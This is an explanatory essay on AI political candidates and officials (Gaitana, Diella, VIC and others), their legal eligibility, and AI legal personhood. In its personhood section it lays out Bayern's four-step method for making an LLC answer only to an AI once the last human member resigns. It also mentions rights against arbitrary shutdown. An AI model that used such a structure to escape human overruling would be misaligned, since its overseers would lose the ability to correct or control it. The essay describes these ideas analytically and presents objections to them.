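Colombia's electoral council first refused to register an AI candidate, according to *세계 첫 'AI 조종' 국회의원 후보 등판* (최, 2026). It then accepted an arrangement in which people would legally hold the seats. Redondo stood for the Indigenous seat in the Senate, and Luz Rincón (Alba Rincón in some reports) stood for the House. The ballot marked both as "IA", the Spanish abbreviation for AI.

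Gaitana won fewer than 3,000 votes, although more than 10,000 people had registered on its platform. Some registrants may have been too young to vote, since the community members who developed it were between 14 and 25. Others were probably just curious.

### A party leader in Japan

Path to Rebirth, a small Japanese party, announced in September 2025 that its next leader would be an AI. Its founder, Shinji Ishimaru, had come second in the 2024 election for governor of Tokyo. He then launched the party, but all 42 of its candidates lost in the Tokyo assembly election of June 2025, and all 10 lost in the upper house election a month later. Ishimaru then left. The party announced its AI leader after these defeats, so they are not evidence of what voters thought of the idea.

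Koki Okumura, a 25-year-old doctoral student who researches AI, won the contest to replace him. Lau and Asada report in *AI have a dream?* that Okumura then announced that the leader would be a chatbot in the form of a penguin. He would hold the title of leader but act as the chatbot's assistant.

Tokyo Weekender quotes Okumura saying that the AI penguin would make decisions for the party, but TRT World's *Japan political party turns to AI leadership after founder quits* explains that he meant matters such as how to share resources among members. The party has no platform and lets its members set their own agendas, so any leader has little power over policy. Okumura had not decided when or how the AI would start.

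Team Mirai, another new Japanese party, used AI very differently. It won 11 seats in the 2026 lower house election, according to *일본 정당 팀미라이 대표 안노 타카히로* (조, 2026). Its leader, Takahiro Anno, is a 35-year-old AI engineer and science fiction writer. The party uses AI to collect and respond to citizens' opinions, which is similar to what AI Steve and Gaitana offered, but it asked people to elect human politicians who use AI.

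This is only one party, and its success may owe more to Anno, its policies or the state of Japanese politics than to its technology. But it is some evidence that voters don't reject every politician closely associated with AI. They may support people who use AI to listen to the public but refuse to elect someone who promises to obey it.

### Albania's minister

Diella, an Albanian AI system, entered government without being elected. It began in January 2025 as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the website where Albanians apply for official documents. JavaNews' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim* quotes the government's claim that Diella had handled 972,000 interactions by September. That month, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as minister of state for artificial intelligence.

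According to Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*, Rama announced that Diella would manage and award all public tenders, the competitions in which companies bid for government contracts. He promised to make them completely free of corruption, a serious problem in Albania and an obstacle to its joining the European Union. The government gave no details of how people would supervise the system.

Rama later described a smaller role for Diella, the minister that was meant to award every contract. Digi24's *Țara considerată laboratorul Europei unde inteligența artificială combate (sau ascunde) corupția* reports that by February 2026 he was saying the government had not given Diella responsibility for governing or for final decisions, and that its job was to process data quickly.

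A year after Diella's appointment, Reida Kashta, head of Albania's procurement agency, said the project was still in development. Officials had only just finished writing its technical specifications, according to ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026). Diella had no ministry, staff or budget of its own.

The opposition asked whom the police would arrest if Diella helped someone commit fraud, and whether it would be the programmer. The government never named a person as legally responsible for Diella's decisions. According to *Zbardhet vendimi për "Diellën"* (2026), the president's decrees made Rama responsible for setting up and running Diella, but that does not show who would answer for a particular contract.

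In October 2026, Albania's Constitutional Court rejected a challenge by 39 opposition members of parliament over Diella, software with the title of minister. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) reports that the court called Diella a platform without legal personality and found no sign that the decrees had made it a member of the cabinet. Responsibility remains with the official or public body that has the legal power to make a decision.

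An AI has no relatives or friends to favour, but it still depends on the people who run it. AKSHI, the state agency that built and manages Diella with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, is under investigation for corruption. Prosecutors say its managers rigged tenders worth tens of millions of euros for a criminal group, allegedly in return for bribes. They charged the agency's director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and a court placed her under house arrest. ABC Color reports no evidence that anyone used Diella in the scheme.

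The case shows a weakness in the argument that a machine would be incorruptible. If an AI chose contractors, officials who might accept bribes would no longer make that decision, but people could bribe whoever controls the AI's data and instructions. A single agency in control of the AI might be a more attractive target than many separate officials, especially if companies and journalists couldn't check how the AI reached its decisions.

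Anila Bisha, the actress whose face and voice Diella uses, sued the government in April 2026 over the use of her likeness. She says she agreed to play a virtual assistant and learned from the television news that the character had become a minister.

In November 2026, Rama announced that work on a new procurement system was ready to begin. According to the government Media and Information Agency's page *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, Diella would gather information about each company from more than 40 public registers, so businesses would no longer have to collect the paperwork themselves. It would also oversee technical requirements, price limits and the evaluation of bids, but people would still make the decisions.

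Rama also announced a second AI, Gjoni, for particular parts of the process. Albeu's *After "Diella," "Gjoni" is created* reports him saying that losing bidders would be able to check every page by hand. These checks would be more useful than using an AI that has no friends, because they would let outsiders find mistakes or fraud, whoever was responsible. They would be less useful if officials approved whatever Diella recommended and only losing bidders looked at the evidence.

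### What people say they would accept

Surveys have found far more openness to AI politicians than these results suggest. In 2021, IE University in Spain published a survey that asked 2,769 people in 11 countries how they would feel about cutting the number of members of their national parliament and giving those seats to an AI with access to their data. Of the European respondents, 51% were in favour.

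Opinion varied widely between countries. In Europe, 66% of people in Spain and 59% in Italy supported the idea, but 69% in the UK opposed it. Outside Europe, 75% of people in China supported it and 60% of Americans opposed it. Younger Europeans were more supportive than older ones.

The question probably encouraged support by combining AI seats with a cut in the number of politicians, which some people would like whoever got the seats. It also gave AI only some of the seats in a parliament. IE University's 2019 survey asked Europeans about letting an AI make important decisions about running their country, and only about a quarter were in favour. Opinion may have changed in two years, but the difference in wording could explain much of the gap.

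In an experiment from the same period, Starke and Lünich (2020), in *Artificial intelligence for political decision-making in the European Union*, asked 572 people to judge decisions made by politicians, by AI, or by the two together. People tended to see decisions by AI alone as illegitimate. They rated the combination about as highly as politicians alone for its process and results, though they thought politicians alone gave citizens more of a say. This distinction between AI that helps politicians and AI that replaces them fits the contrast between Team Mirai and the AI candidates.

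Both surveys and the experiment predate ChatGPT, and more recent evidence suggests that the US public is less friendly to AI. In *Data centres to deepfakes*, Birnbaum and Allison describe growing resentment of AI among both Republicans and Democrats during the 2026 midterm campaign. Voters blamed it for higher electricity bills and feared for their jobs. Polls showed hostility rising among young people, the age group that had been most open to AI politicians in Europe. But someone can oppose a nearby data centre and still think an AI would govern better than Congress, so these polls are only indirect evidence of how voters would view AI politicians.

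### Why so few people vote for them

Part of the gap between surveys and votes comes from comparing different countries. AI Steve ran in the UK and VIC in the US, where most people in the 2021 survey opposed AI members of parliament. Nobody has run a comparable campaign in Spain. But even in the UK, the 31% of respondents who did not oppose them is about 100 times AI Steve's 0.3% of the vote.

Much of the remaining gap arises because surveys and elections offer people different choices. Survey respondents say whether they would accept an AI, usually as an alternative to politicians in general, while voters have to prefer one particular AI to every other candidate, including some they already know and like. For example, if 30% of voters would accept an AI and 5% of those prefer the one on the ballot, it would win 1.5% of the vote.

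Survey answers also have no consequences. Someone annoyed with politicians can tell a researcher to replace them with an AI, then think more carefully when voting on who should run the local police. Voters may also avoid a candidate who seems certain to lose, and they have to trust the human stand-in as well as the AI.

The low vote counts don't reliably measure hostility to AI, because Endacott and Miller were little-known candidates without a major party behind them, and most such candidates lose badly. AI may even have helped by bringing them attention. Miller's campaign received coverage in Europe and Asia, and he might have won fewer than 327 votes if he had promised to make the decisions himself.

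An experiment could separate these effects by describing the same candidate to two randomly chosen groups and telling only one that the candidate would follow an AI. It should name realistic opponents and vary how well known the candidate is. A famous politician who promised to obey an AI would be a much stronger test of voters' attitudes than a library employee running with a chatbot, but no campaign so far has had such a candidate.

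## Whether the law lets an AI hold office

Every AI candidate that reached a ballot needed a human being to stand for election, because eligibility rules assume that candidates are people. For federal office in the United States, the Constitution sets these requirements:

| Office | Minimum age | Citizenship | Residence | Year a system created in 2026 would reach the age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House of Representatives | 25 | Citizen for 7 years | Lives in the state when elected | 2051 |
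| Senate | 30 | Citizen for 9 years | Lives in the state when elected | 2056 |
| President | 35 | Natural-born citizen | US resident for 14 years | 2061 |

These rules concern facts about a human life, so being good at the job wouldn't help an AI meet them. Someone would have to decide what counts as an AI's birth or home. A senator has to live in the state that elects them, for example, but a model can run in data centres in Virginia and Oregon at the same time.

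State law decides who can be a mayor, and Wyoming officials had to apply it to a chatbot in 2024.

### Wyoming's ruling on VIC

Debra Lee, the clerk of Laramie County, explained in *Statement on Laramie County ballot and Cheyenne mayoral candidate Victor Miller* (2024) that VIC could not run for mayor of Cheyenne because it was not a registered voter. Wyoming law allows only qualified electors to be candidates, and a qualified elector must be an adult US citizen who lives in the state and has registered to vote.

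Lee also explained why Miller could not appear on the ballot under the name VIC. To avoid confusing voters, Wyoming may print the name by which a candidate is generally known. But Miller was not generally known as VIC, and he had repeatedly told reporters that he was the "meat avatar" and VIC was a separate program, so printing VIC's name would have confused voters.

The rule that candidates must be electors would keep any AI off the ballot, however capable it was. Legal personhood alone would not change that, because the AI would also need the right to vote.

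Lee did not object to Miller's promise to let VIC make every decision. Miller was a registered voter who had filed in person, and his name stayed on the ballot.

### Atkinson's case for an AI president

Atkinson argues that an AI could meet the current requirements for the US presidency. He illustrates this with a story about President Letni, a machine that was built by a technology company in Mountain View, California, and is about to give its 29th State of the Union address. In the story, documents prove that Letni was at least 35 when it first ran, and it had lived in the US long enough to qualify. Scholars disagreed about whether it was "natural born" and a "citizen", and the voters settled the question by electing it.

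But winning an election does not make an ineligible person eligible. Under the Twentieth Amendment, if Americans elected a 30-year-old president, the new vice president would act as president until someone qualified. Courts might hesitate to overrule millions of voters, but that would be a political reason to let Letni serve and would not show that it met the requirements.

Atkinson's argument is strongest on the word "person", since a legal person need not be human. But the Coca-Cola Company is a legal person, is over 35 and has been based in Atlanta for more than a century, and nobody thinks it could be president. Atkinson could reply that an AI, unlike a company, might think and decide for itself. That difference is real, but the Constitution doesn't mention it, so a court would have to add it.

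"Natural born" is harder for an AI to satisfy. Lawyers use the phrase to distinguish people who were citizens at birth from those who were naturalised later. Its exact meaning is unsettled, as *Reflections on the “Natural Born Citizen” Clause* explains using the case of Ted Cruz, who was born in Canada to an American mother. Voters challenged his eligibility in several state courts, but he withdrew from the Republican primary race before anyone settled the question authoritatively. The Supreme Court has never decided whether someone who is a citizen at birth only because of a federal statute is natural born.

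That dispute is about which births count. In an article listed in Georgetown Law's *Related Citations*, Christina Lohman concludes that the framers meant to include the foreign-born children of American parents. Atkinson goes much further, asking whether being created by humans and being aware of one's own existence could amount to natural birth, which would stretch "born" to include manufacture.

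On "citizen", he asks whether refusing citizenship to a machine as intelligent as a human would make it property, and so a slave. This is a moral argument for changing the law and weak evidence of what the law means now. Millions of foreign residents are neither citizens nor property, and an AI could likewise be neither. Under the Fourteenth Amendment, people become citizens by being born or naturalised in the US, so an AI would have to count as "born" or "naturalised".

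Congress could make Atkinson's case stronger without amending the Constitution. If it passed a law naturalising an AI and the courts upheld it, the AI could enter the House after seven years and the Senate after nine. It still couldn't be president, because a naturalised citizen is not natural born. But if Congress declared that every AI built in the US was a citizen from the moment of its creation, the Supreme Court would have to decide whether building something counts as a birth, and whether someone who is a citizen at birth only by statute is natural born, which it never decided in Cruz's case.

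### The age rule

If a court did count creation as birth, a system created in October 2026 would turn 25 in October 2051 and could then meet the age rule for the House. It would turn 35 in October 2061, nine months after that year's presidential inauguration. On the usual reading, a president must be 35 by the time they take office, so the system's term could begin no earlier than January 2065.

The required years of citizenship could further delay a seat in Congress. If the same system became a citizen in 2050, it could not serve in the House until 2057 or the Senate until 2059.

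It is also unclear whether an AI's age would be that of its current model or that of the product. AI companies often replace their models within a year or two, so if each new model started again at zero, probably none would reach 25. If age were counted from the product's launch instead, a 35-year-old product could be running a model finished last week. Atkinson's story avoids the problem by treating Letni as a single continuous individual.

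An AI's lawyers might argue that the minimum age of 35 stands for maturity. Legal scholars have explored whether the age limit has a fixed meaning. In an article included in the Georgetown list, M.B.W. Sinclair examines five arguments that it doesn't and finds them unpersuasive.

### Who would need an amendment

Amending the Constitution normally takes a two-thirds vote in both the House and the Senate, followed by approval from three-quarters of the states, or 38 of the 50. Two-thirds of the states can also ask for a convention to propose amendments, but they have never succeeded in calling one. Either way, 13 states can block an amendment by refusing to approve it, and the 13 least populous states contain less than 5% of the population.

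How courts read the existing text determines whether supporters or opponents of an AI president would need those 38 states. Tom's Guide's *Could an AI ever be president* takes the common view that the requirements rule out an AI, so supporters would need an amendment. Atkinson thinks opponents would need one, and suggests limiting the presidency to humans with biological brains. If courts agreed with him, 13 states friendly to AI could block such an amendment and keep the office open to AI.

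His reading is unlikely to succeed today because a court would have to accept unusual meanings for several words at once. But judges can change how they interpret a text without any state's approval, so opponents of an AI president might not want to rely on the current interpretation forever.

### How Colombia handled Gaitana

The qualifications for Congress in Colombia's constitution also describe a human candidate. Members of the House must be at least 25, and senators must be at least 30 and Colombian by birth. A candidate for an Indigenous seat in the Senate must have held traditional authority in their community or led an Indigenous organisation.

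Colombian authorities can check such requirements before the vote. The National Electoral Council circulated evidence in a case about whether another candidate for an Indigenous seat was qualified to represent Indigenous communities (CNE, 2026). Presidential candidates must obtain a certificate of eligibility from the Council of State, a high court, according to the *manual de inscripcion presidente 2026* of the Registraduría, the agency that organises elections.

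Reports disagree about whether Colombia's electoral authorities accepted an AI or a human as a candidate when they registered Gaitana IA, the AI platform that ran for Congress in March 2026. Latin America Reports' *Gaitana IA* (2026) describes an AI candidate on the ballot but quotes a co-founder who says humans led the project. The Registraduría settled the question when it told the news agency AFP that this was legally a human candidate campaigning through an AI platform, according to El Dínamo's *Una candidata creada con IA en Colombia busca un escaño indígena* (2026). La República's *Podemos llegar al mundo* (2026) adds that Gaitana's Senate votes counted as votes for Carlos Redondo, the engineer who started the project.

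The claim that the electoral council first rejected an AI candidate as unconstitutional is less certain. 최 reports it as fact, as does El Español's *Gaitana, la candidata indígena a las elecciones legislativas de Colombia* (2026), which draws on an interview with Redondo. KienyKe's *Gaitana* attributes it to the campaign team. None of the three quotes a decision by the council, so they may all depend on what the campaign said. A rejection would fit the constitution's requirements, but the story would also suit a campaign that wanted to look like a pioneer.

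Colombia's outcome was close to Wyoming's, since in both places only a person could run, and the person's promise didn't prevent them from running. But Colombia allowed the label "IA" (AI) on the ballot, while Lee thought that naming VIC there would mislead voters.

A later Colombian case suggests that a promise to obey an AI would probably not disqualify a candidate, since an oath to another country did not. In June 2026, the council voted 8 to 1 against cancelling the presidential candidacy of Abelardo de la Espriella, whose opponents objected to his US citizenship and his oath of loyalty to a foreign state. El Espectador's *CNE negó solicitud de revocatoria contra Abelardo de la Espriella* quotes the reasoning that supposed loyalties and possible conflicts of interest could not become new grounds for exclusion when the constitution does not list them.

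The US Supreme Court similarly held in *Powell v. McCormack* (1969) that the House cannot refuse to seat an elected member who meets the Constitution's requirements. The House could still expel a member for obeying an AI, but that takes a two-thirds vote.

### What limits a human stand-in

A stand-in who wins after promising to vote as an AI directs has no legal duty to keep that promise. American courts do not enforce campaign promises as contracts. France's constitution voids any binding instruction to a member of parliament, and Germany's makes members answerable only to their conscience. Members in either country could choose to follow an AI on every vote, but nobody could force them to continue.

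Colombia makes an exception for mayors and governors. The programme they register as candidates binds them, and voters can try to recall them for failing to carry it out. Redondo told La República that his team had no clear strategy yet for the local elections due in two years. If a team member became mayor after registering a promise to follow Gaitana, they could lose the job for breaking it.

Elsewhere, recall is a weaker check. Voters cannot recall a member of the US Congress, though 19 states let them recall state officials. In the UK, where AI Steve's creator promised to vote as it required, a recall petition can begin only after certain kinds of criminal conviction or a long enough suspension from the House of Commons. Voters there could not recall an MP just for keeping or breaking a promise to vote as an AI required.

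Bans on delegating official powers affect mayors and ministers more than legislators. Legislators may take advice from anyone, and members of Congress do not have to answer in court for their votes. But laws often assign decisions on individual cases, such as planning applications, to a mayor or minister. If that official lets someone else decide without legal authority, a court may cancel the decision.

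This happened in England in *Lavender v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970). The housing minister had refused permission to dig for sand and gravel on good farmland because his policy was to refuse whenever the agriculture minister objected. The court cancelled the refusal because he had in effect let the agriculture minister decide. A mayor who vowed never to overrule an AI would invite the same challenge wherever courts apply a similar rule. A mayor who followed the AI quietly would be harder to catch, because the signed letter can look the same whether he copied the AI's answer or weighed it as advice. Miller's plan to film his laptop would have given his opponents evidence that he was copying the AI's answers.

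Criminal law also limits how far a stand-in can defer to an AI. If an AI told a mayor to destroy public records and the mayor did so, the mayor would be responsible and could not shift the blame to software that no court can punish. To avoid prison, a stand-in would therefore have to read the AI's instructions and sometimes refuse them. Taking money in return for obeying the AI would probably be bribery, even if each of its decisions was lawful. A stand-in who unknowingly approved a contract for a company that had bribed the AI's operator would be harder to convict, because bribery normally requires intent. The operator would be the more likely defendant.

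### Who holds the power

The law therefore makes it much harder for an AI to hold office itself than for a person to hold office and follow an AI's instructions. An AI president would need citizenship, a recognised birth and 35 years of continuous existence, or a constitutional amendment removing those requirements. A human stand-in would only have to be eligible and win the election. The obstacle to electing a stand-in is voters' reluctance, which persuasion might overcome without any change in the law.

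Legally, the stand-in holds all the power, because only the stand-in's vote or signature counts. The job also includes work that an AI's instructions might not cover. Lechterman, in *The Perfect Politician*, points out that elected officials negotiate compromises, manage staff, sit on committees and meet people affected by their decisions. He thinks a chatbot could not do this without human supervision, though a much more advanced AI might. A stand-in who follows the AI on every vote could still influence which deals reach a vote.

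If the stand-in keeps the promise strictly, much of this power passes to the operator, the person or team that runs the AI. Redondo told the news agency EFE, according to El Español, that an operator would upload each bill to Gaitana's platform before the AI summarised it. An operator who uploaded a bill late or left out an amendment could change the result without altering the AI or hacking the voting system. In Cheyenne, Miller was both the operator and the stand-in.

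The model's supplier has a different kind of power. It can change or withdraw the model, as OpenAI tried to do with VIC, but it may know little about a particular town's decisions. Its influence would grow if many officials relied on the same model, because one update could affect them all at once.

An AI might also make the official more powerful. A speech published by LawAI, an institute that studies law and AI, argues that human limitations have always restrained American presidents, even as the telegraph and television extended their power, and that AI removes those limitations. A president who could direct an AI to do the work of thousands of staff would depend less on people who might object. A stand-in who has promised to obey the AI, rather than command it, gains the same capacity for work but gives up the choice of what to do with it. Unless the stand-in is also the operator, that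 choice may belong to someone who was not on the ballot.

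## What legal rights and protection from discrimination would require

An official who had promised to follow an AI could introduce a bill to give it legal rights. The bill would have to specify which rights, because the law grants private-law rights, political rights and protection from discrimination separately. The bill could also protect AI from harm, for example by forbidding anyone to delete an AI without good reason.

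People can support one of these without the others. Salib and Goldstein argue for private-law rights but doubt that a right against arbitrary shutdown would reduce the risk of conflict between humans and AI.

Companies have had private-law rights for centuries without getting the other rights. A company's shareholders can vote to dissolve it, so it has no right to go on existing. It can't vote either, although the US Supreme Court ruled in *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010) that companies may spend unlimited amounts on political advertising if they act independently of candidates. The table compares the position of several groups in US law.

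| | Protection from harm | Private-law rights | Protection from discrimination | Political rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pet dog | Yes, from cruelty | No | No | No |
| Company | For its property, not its existence | Yes | In a few cases | No vote |
| Foreign resident | Yes | Yes | Yes | No vote in federal elections |
| Ten-year-old citizen | Yes | Limited | Yes | No vote |
| AI system | No | No | No | No |

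Animal cruelty laws protect dogs but don't apply to harming a company. A company can own property, including a dog. An AI is currently property too. Its owner can sue someone who damages it, as a car owner can, but is also free to delete it.

Legislators can give companies a political right. In the City of London, the capital's financial district, businesses appoint voters for local elections, and larger employers can appoint more of them. Those voters are people. Businesses have this power because Parliament gave it to them, so owning property would not be enough to get it.

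### Routes to legal personhood

*Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) describes two competing theories of what a legal person is. On the dominant "orthodox" theory, anything with legal rights or duties is a legal person, which already includes ships and municipalities. On the "bundle" theory, personhood is a cluster of separate rights and duties, and something can have more or fewer of them. An AI with a single enforceable right would be a person on the orthodox theory, but might have only a small part of personhood on the bundle theory.

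US law has no objective test for legal personhood, according to Stephen Martin, who writes online about AI welfare and personhood. He quotes a paper by the law professor Nadia Banteka, who found that courts almost never consider intelligence or awareness when they decide whether an artificial entity is a person, and consider autonomy in only 2% of cases. Greater intelligence would therefore not bring an AI much closer to personhood under the courts' current approach. An AI would still need a legislature or a court to recognise it, or a company through which it could act.

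A statute is the most direct route, because legislators can choose which rights to include. New Zealand's parliament made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, with human guardians to act on its behalf. Voters can sometimes grant rights themselves. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports that voters in Everett, Washington, gave the Snohomish River legal rights in 2024.

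The European Parliament came closest to proposing such a law for AI. In February 2017 it voted 396 to 123 for a resolution asking the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons" in the long run. Members wanted to settle who should pay when a robot that makes its own decisions causes damage. They did not propose giving robots a vote or protecting them from discrimination.

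More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea in 2018, and critics feared that manufacturers would use it to escape responsibility. The Commission never proposed such a status. In October 2020, Parliament itself concluded that AI systems did not need legal personality.

A court could recognise an AI without waiting for a legislature, perhaps for only one purpose. But courts have been cautious about recognising other non-humans. In 2022, New York's highest court ruled five to two that Happy, an elephant at the Bronx Zoo, was not a person who could challenge her confinement. Courts in such cases often tell campaigners to ask the legislature instead, a practice Liebman urges judges to stop. Courts would probably tell an AI's lawyers the same thing, even in states where the legislature has already refused.

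The third possibility is to use a company that already has rights. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, described in 2014 how someone might do this with a limited liability company (LLC), whose owners are called members:

1. A person sets up an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The person adopts an operating agreement that commits the company to doing whatever an AI decides.
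3. The person puts money or other property into the company.
4. The person resigns, leaving an LLC with no members and an AI in control.

The last step is difficult because, under a model law that many US states have adopted, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern thinks the operating agreement can override that rule. Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who has written a detailed reply, doubts that courts would read the law to allow a company with no people behind it. Two companies that owned each other might avoid the 90-day rule, but a court could object that they too have no people behind them.

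Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, accepts that an algorithm could control a company and considers this dangerous. Criminals could use such companies. States that compete for company registrations would have little incentive to ban them.

Even if Bayern's method works, the rights belong to the company. Someone could replace the AI with a different model, and the company would still own its bank account. It would be simpler for people to remain members and let an AI make the decisions, but then they could overrule it.

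### State laws that deny AI personhood

American legislatures have mostly moved in the opposite direction from the European Parliament's proposal. Idaho passed the first law against AI personhood in 2022. By June 2026, The Regulatory Review counted nine states that had passed or considered laws denying AI personhood or consciousness, and a Kentucky legislator announced another proposal that September.

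| State | Effect of the law or bill on AI | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Forbids granting it personhood | Law since 2022 |
| North Dakota | Defines "person" but does not ban AI personhood | Law since 2023 |
| Utah | Bars government bodies from granting or recognising its personhood | In force since May 2024 |
| Tennessee | Excludes it from the meaning of "person" in state law | Law since April 2026 |
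| Oklahoma | Would have denied it personhood and legal rights | Passed the House in March 2026, then stalled in the Senate |
| Missouri | Would have declared it non-sentient and denied it personhood | Died in May 2026 |
| Ohio | Would also bar it from marriage, company office and property | In committee in November 2026 |
| South Carolina, Washington | Would copy Utah's list of non-persons | Pending in June 2026, according to The Regulatory Review |
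| Kentucky | Would confirm that it is not a person | Announced in September 2026 |

Idaho's one-sentence law provides that AI, non-human animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements" "shall not be granted personhood". Liebman says the law's sponsor, Tammy Nichols, warned her colleagues about orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots.

North Dakota's bill originally included a similar ban, which even covered corporations. Liebman explains that legislators removed the ban before passing the bill and kept only a general definition of "person". The Regulatory Review groups North Dakota's law with those of Idaho and Utah, but it does much less than they do.

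Utah's ban is the most carefully drafted. The Utah Legislature's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) bars legal personhood for AI, along with land, weather, plants and astronomical objects. It defines legal personhood as the legal rights and obligations of an individual, or of a person other than an individual, which rules out treating an AI like a company as well as like a human. But the definition doesn't make clear whether one right, such as the right to hold a bank account, would amount to personhood.

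The bill's sponsor, Walt Brooks, said it identified personhood with being human, "and that's it". Yet companies are legal persons in Utah. Liebman cites an article by Linda Halsey (2024), who finds a similar conflict in Idaho, where the law denies personhood to an AI but could recognise a company that an AI runs. The bans may still allow Bayern's method, at least if the AI claims no rights of its own.

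The Nonhuman Rights Project, a group that campaigns for animals, calls Utah's law vague and unconstitutional in its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025). The Regulatory Review reported in June 2026 that the group also objects that the legislature has taken a decision away from the courts, and that the case was still pending.

In the Tennessee House GOP's *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026), the sponsors of a bill to remove AI from the definition of "person" cite chatbots on election ballots, including in Wyoming. The Wyoming ballot actually named Victor Miller, the human behind the chatbot VIC, so that change would not have kept him off it.

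As first filed, *Tennessee Senate Bill SB0837* (2025) keeps corporations within the definition of "person" but excludes AI, software and any type of machine. The bill-tracking site FastDemocracy records votes of 26 to 6 and 93 to 2 before the bill became law. Its summary of the final text mentions only the word "person", but the law firm Orrick reports that the law also excludes AI from "human being", "life" and "natural person".

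### Ohio's House Bill 469

The Ohio General Assembly's proposed *H. B. No. 469* goes further than the laws already in force. It would declare every AI system non-sentient, expressly including artificial superintelligence. It would void any marriage to an AI. It would also void any appointment of an AI as a company director or manager, which would block Bayern's plan more effectively than Utah's law does. An AI could not own or control property, and anything it earned would belong to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating it.

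The bill also makes an AI's owner or user responsible for the harm it causes. *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (Strohacker, 2025), a summary for legislators, lists the ban on AI bearing liability beside the bans on AI marrying and owning property. The liability ban fits the practical worry of sponsors in Ohio and elsewhere that companies would blame their software for accidents. Some sponsors also have religious reasons. Ohio's Thaddeus Claggett said that AI will never develop inner experience because humans bear God's image.

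The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* lists three committee hearings, the last in November 2025. The only witness registered as an opponent was from TechNet, a technology industry group. A year later, News 5 Cleveland's *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends* reported that the committee's chair, Claggett himself, considered none of its eight AI bills ready for a vote. Legislators had until mid-December to act.

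Opposition elsewhere also had little to do with AI's interests. Oklahoma's bill passed the House 94 to 2, but HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) quotes its sponsor, Cody Maynard, as saying it "got caught up in the Senate", along with many others. A Missouri House committee approved a version 10 to 0. ungovr, a legislation-tracking site, attributes its failure partly to fears that state AI rules could cost Missouri nearly $900 million in federal broadband funding. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* reports that the White House intervened against a separate Missouri bill that combined a personhood ban with rules on deepfakes.

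Kentucky's proposal to deny AI personhood comes from a Democrat, Adrielle Camuel, so the idea is not confined to Republicans. Her bill would also stop people from using AI to avoid criminal liability, according to *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026).

The Regulatory Review criticises these laws for settling the question permanently. It would prefer bans that expire after ten years unless legislators renew them, or that trigger a review if a scientific body such as the National Academies finds that the evidence has changed. But the existing laws aren't permanent, because a later legislature can repeal any of them by an ordinary majority. If persuasive AI helped its allies win a state, they could repeal that state's ban. Congress could also override state bans where it has the power to legislate.

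### What anti-discrimination law protects

No legislature is known to have considered a bill that would protect AI systems from discrimination. Almost all law on AI and discrimination protects people from decisions that AI makes or influences. Colorado, for example, now requires companies to tell people when AI influences a decision about their job, education, housing or banking, according to HPPR.

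To protect the AI itself, legislators would have to change several parts of an existing law or write a new one. In the US, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids job discrimination by employers with at least 15 employees. The UK's Equality Act 2010, which applies mainly in Great Britain, covers much more of daily life.

| | Title VII | Equality Act | What an AI would need |
|---|---|---|---|
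| Who may complain | An "individual" | A "person", sometimes including a company | Recognition as one |
| Protected characteristics | Race, colour, religion, sex, national origin | Nine, including age, disability and race | A new one, such as being artificial |
| Settings | Employment | Work, services, housing, education and associations | The legal ability to take part |
| Excuses for unequal treatment | Genuine job requirements, but not for race or colour | Genuine job requirements, with a broader excuse for age | Rules on when people may prefer humans |
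| Enforcement | The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and courts | Tribunals, courts and the Equality and Human Rights Commission | Someone to bring a claim |

Legal personhood would not be enough to protect an AI from employment discrimination under Title VII. The law defines "person" to include companies, but it protects only an "individual" from discrimination by an employer. In *Mohamad v. Palestinian Authority* (2012), the Supreme Court ruled that "individual" in a different statute meant a human being. A federal appeals court relied on that ruling in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) in deciding that an AI could not be an inventor under patent law. Congress would probably have to change the word "individual" in Title VII to protect an AI.

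The Equality Act is more flexible about who can complain. In *EAD Solicitors v Abrams* (2015), a solicitor had set up a company to take his place as a member of his law firm. When he reached the age at which he would have retired, the firm objected to the company remaining a member. An appeal tribunal allowed the company to claim discrimination based on the solicitor's age.

American courts have also allowed some minority-owned companies to sue over race discrimination under laws other than Title VII. A company run by an AI might be able to sue under these laws if someone mistreated it because of its human owner's race, but it couldn't sue because a customer disliked AI.

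Neither law lists being artificial as a protected characteristic. Judges can sometimes give an existing characteristic a wider meaning. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court reasoned that an employer who fires a man for being attracted to men, but would keep a woman attracted to men, treats him worse because of his sex. It's hard to see how a similar argument could show that treating an AI worse for being software is discrimination based on race or sex.

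Legislators can add a protected characteristic to discrimination law even before discrimination based on it becomes common. Congress banned job discrimination based on genetic information in 2008, when few employers had used such information. Cities can also add characteristics, as New York did for height and weight in 2023. A sympathetic city might protect AI long before Congress does, though not in Utah, where the state's ban on legal personhood for AI also applies to local governments.

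Legislators would also have to define the new characteristic. Ohio's bill defines AI broadly enough to include rules-based software that imitates human problem solving. If a law to protect AI used that definition, it might cover tax software.

The new characteristic could protect humans as well. Sex discrimination law protects both men and women, and a ban on discrimination between humans and AI might work the same way. An employee who lost their job because the employer preferred an AI could then sue. AI companies might not welcome such a law, because it would make it harder for their customers to replace people with AI.

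### Elections are outside these laws

Title VII would not help an AI win or keep public office, because its definition of "employee" excludes people elected to state or local office. It also excludes an elected official's personal staff, policy-making appointees and immediate advisers on the powers of the office, unless civil service laws cover them. A separate law protects some of those staff and advisers, but not the elected officials.

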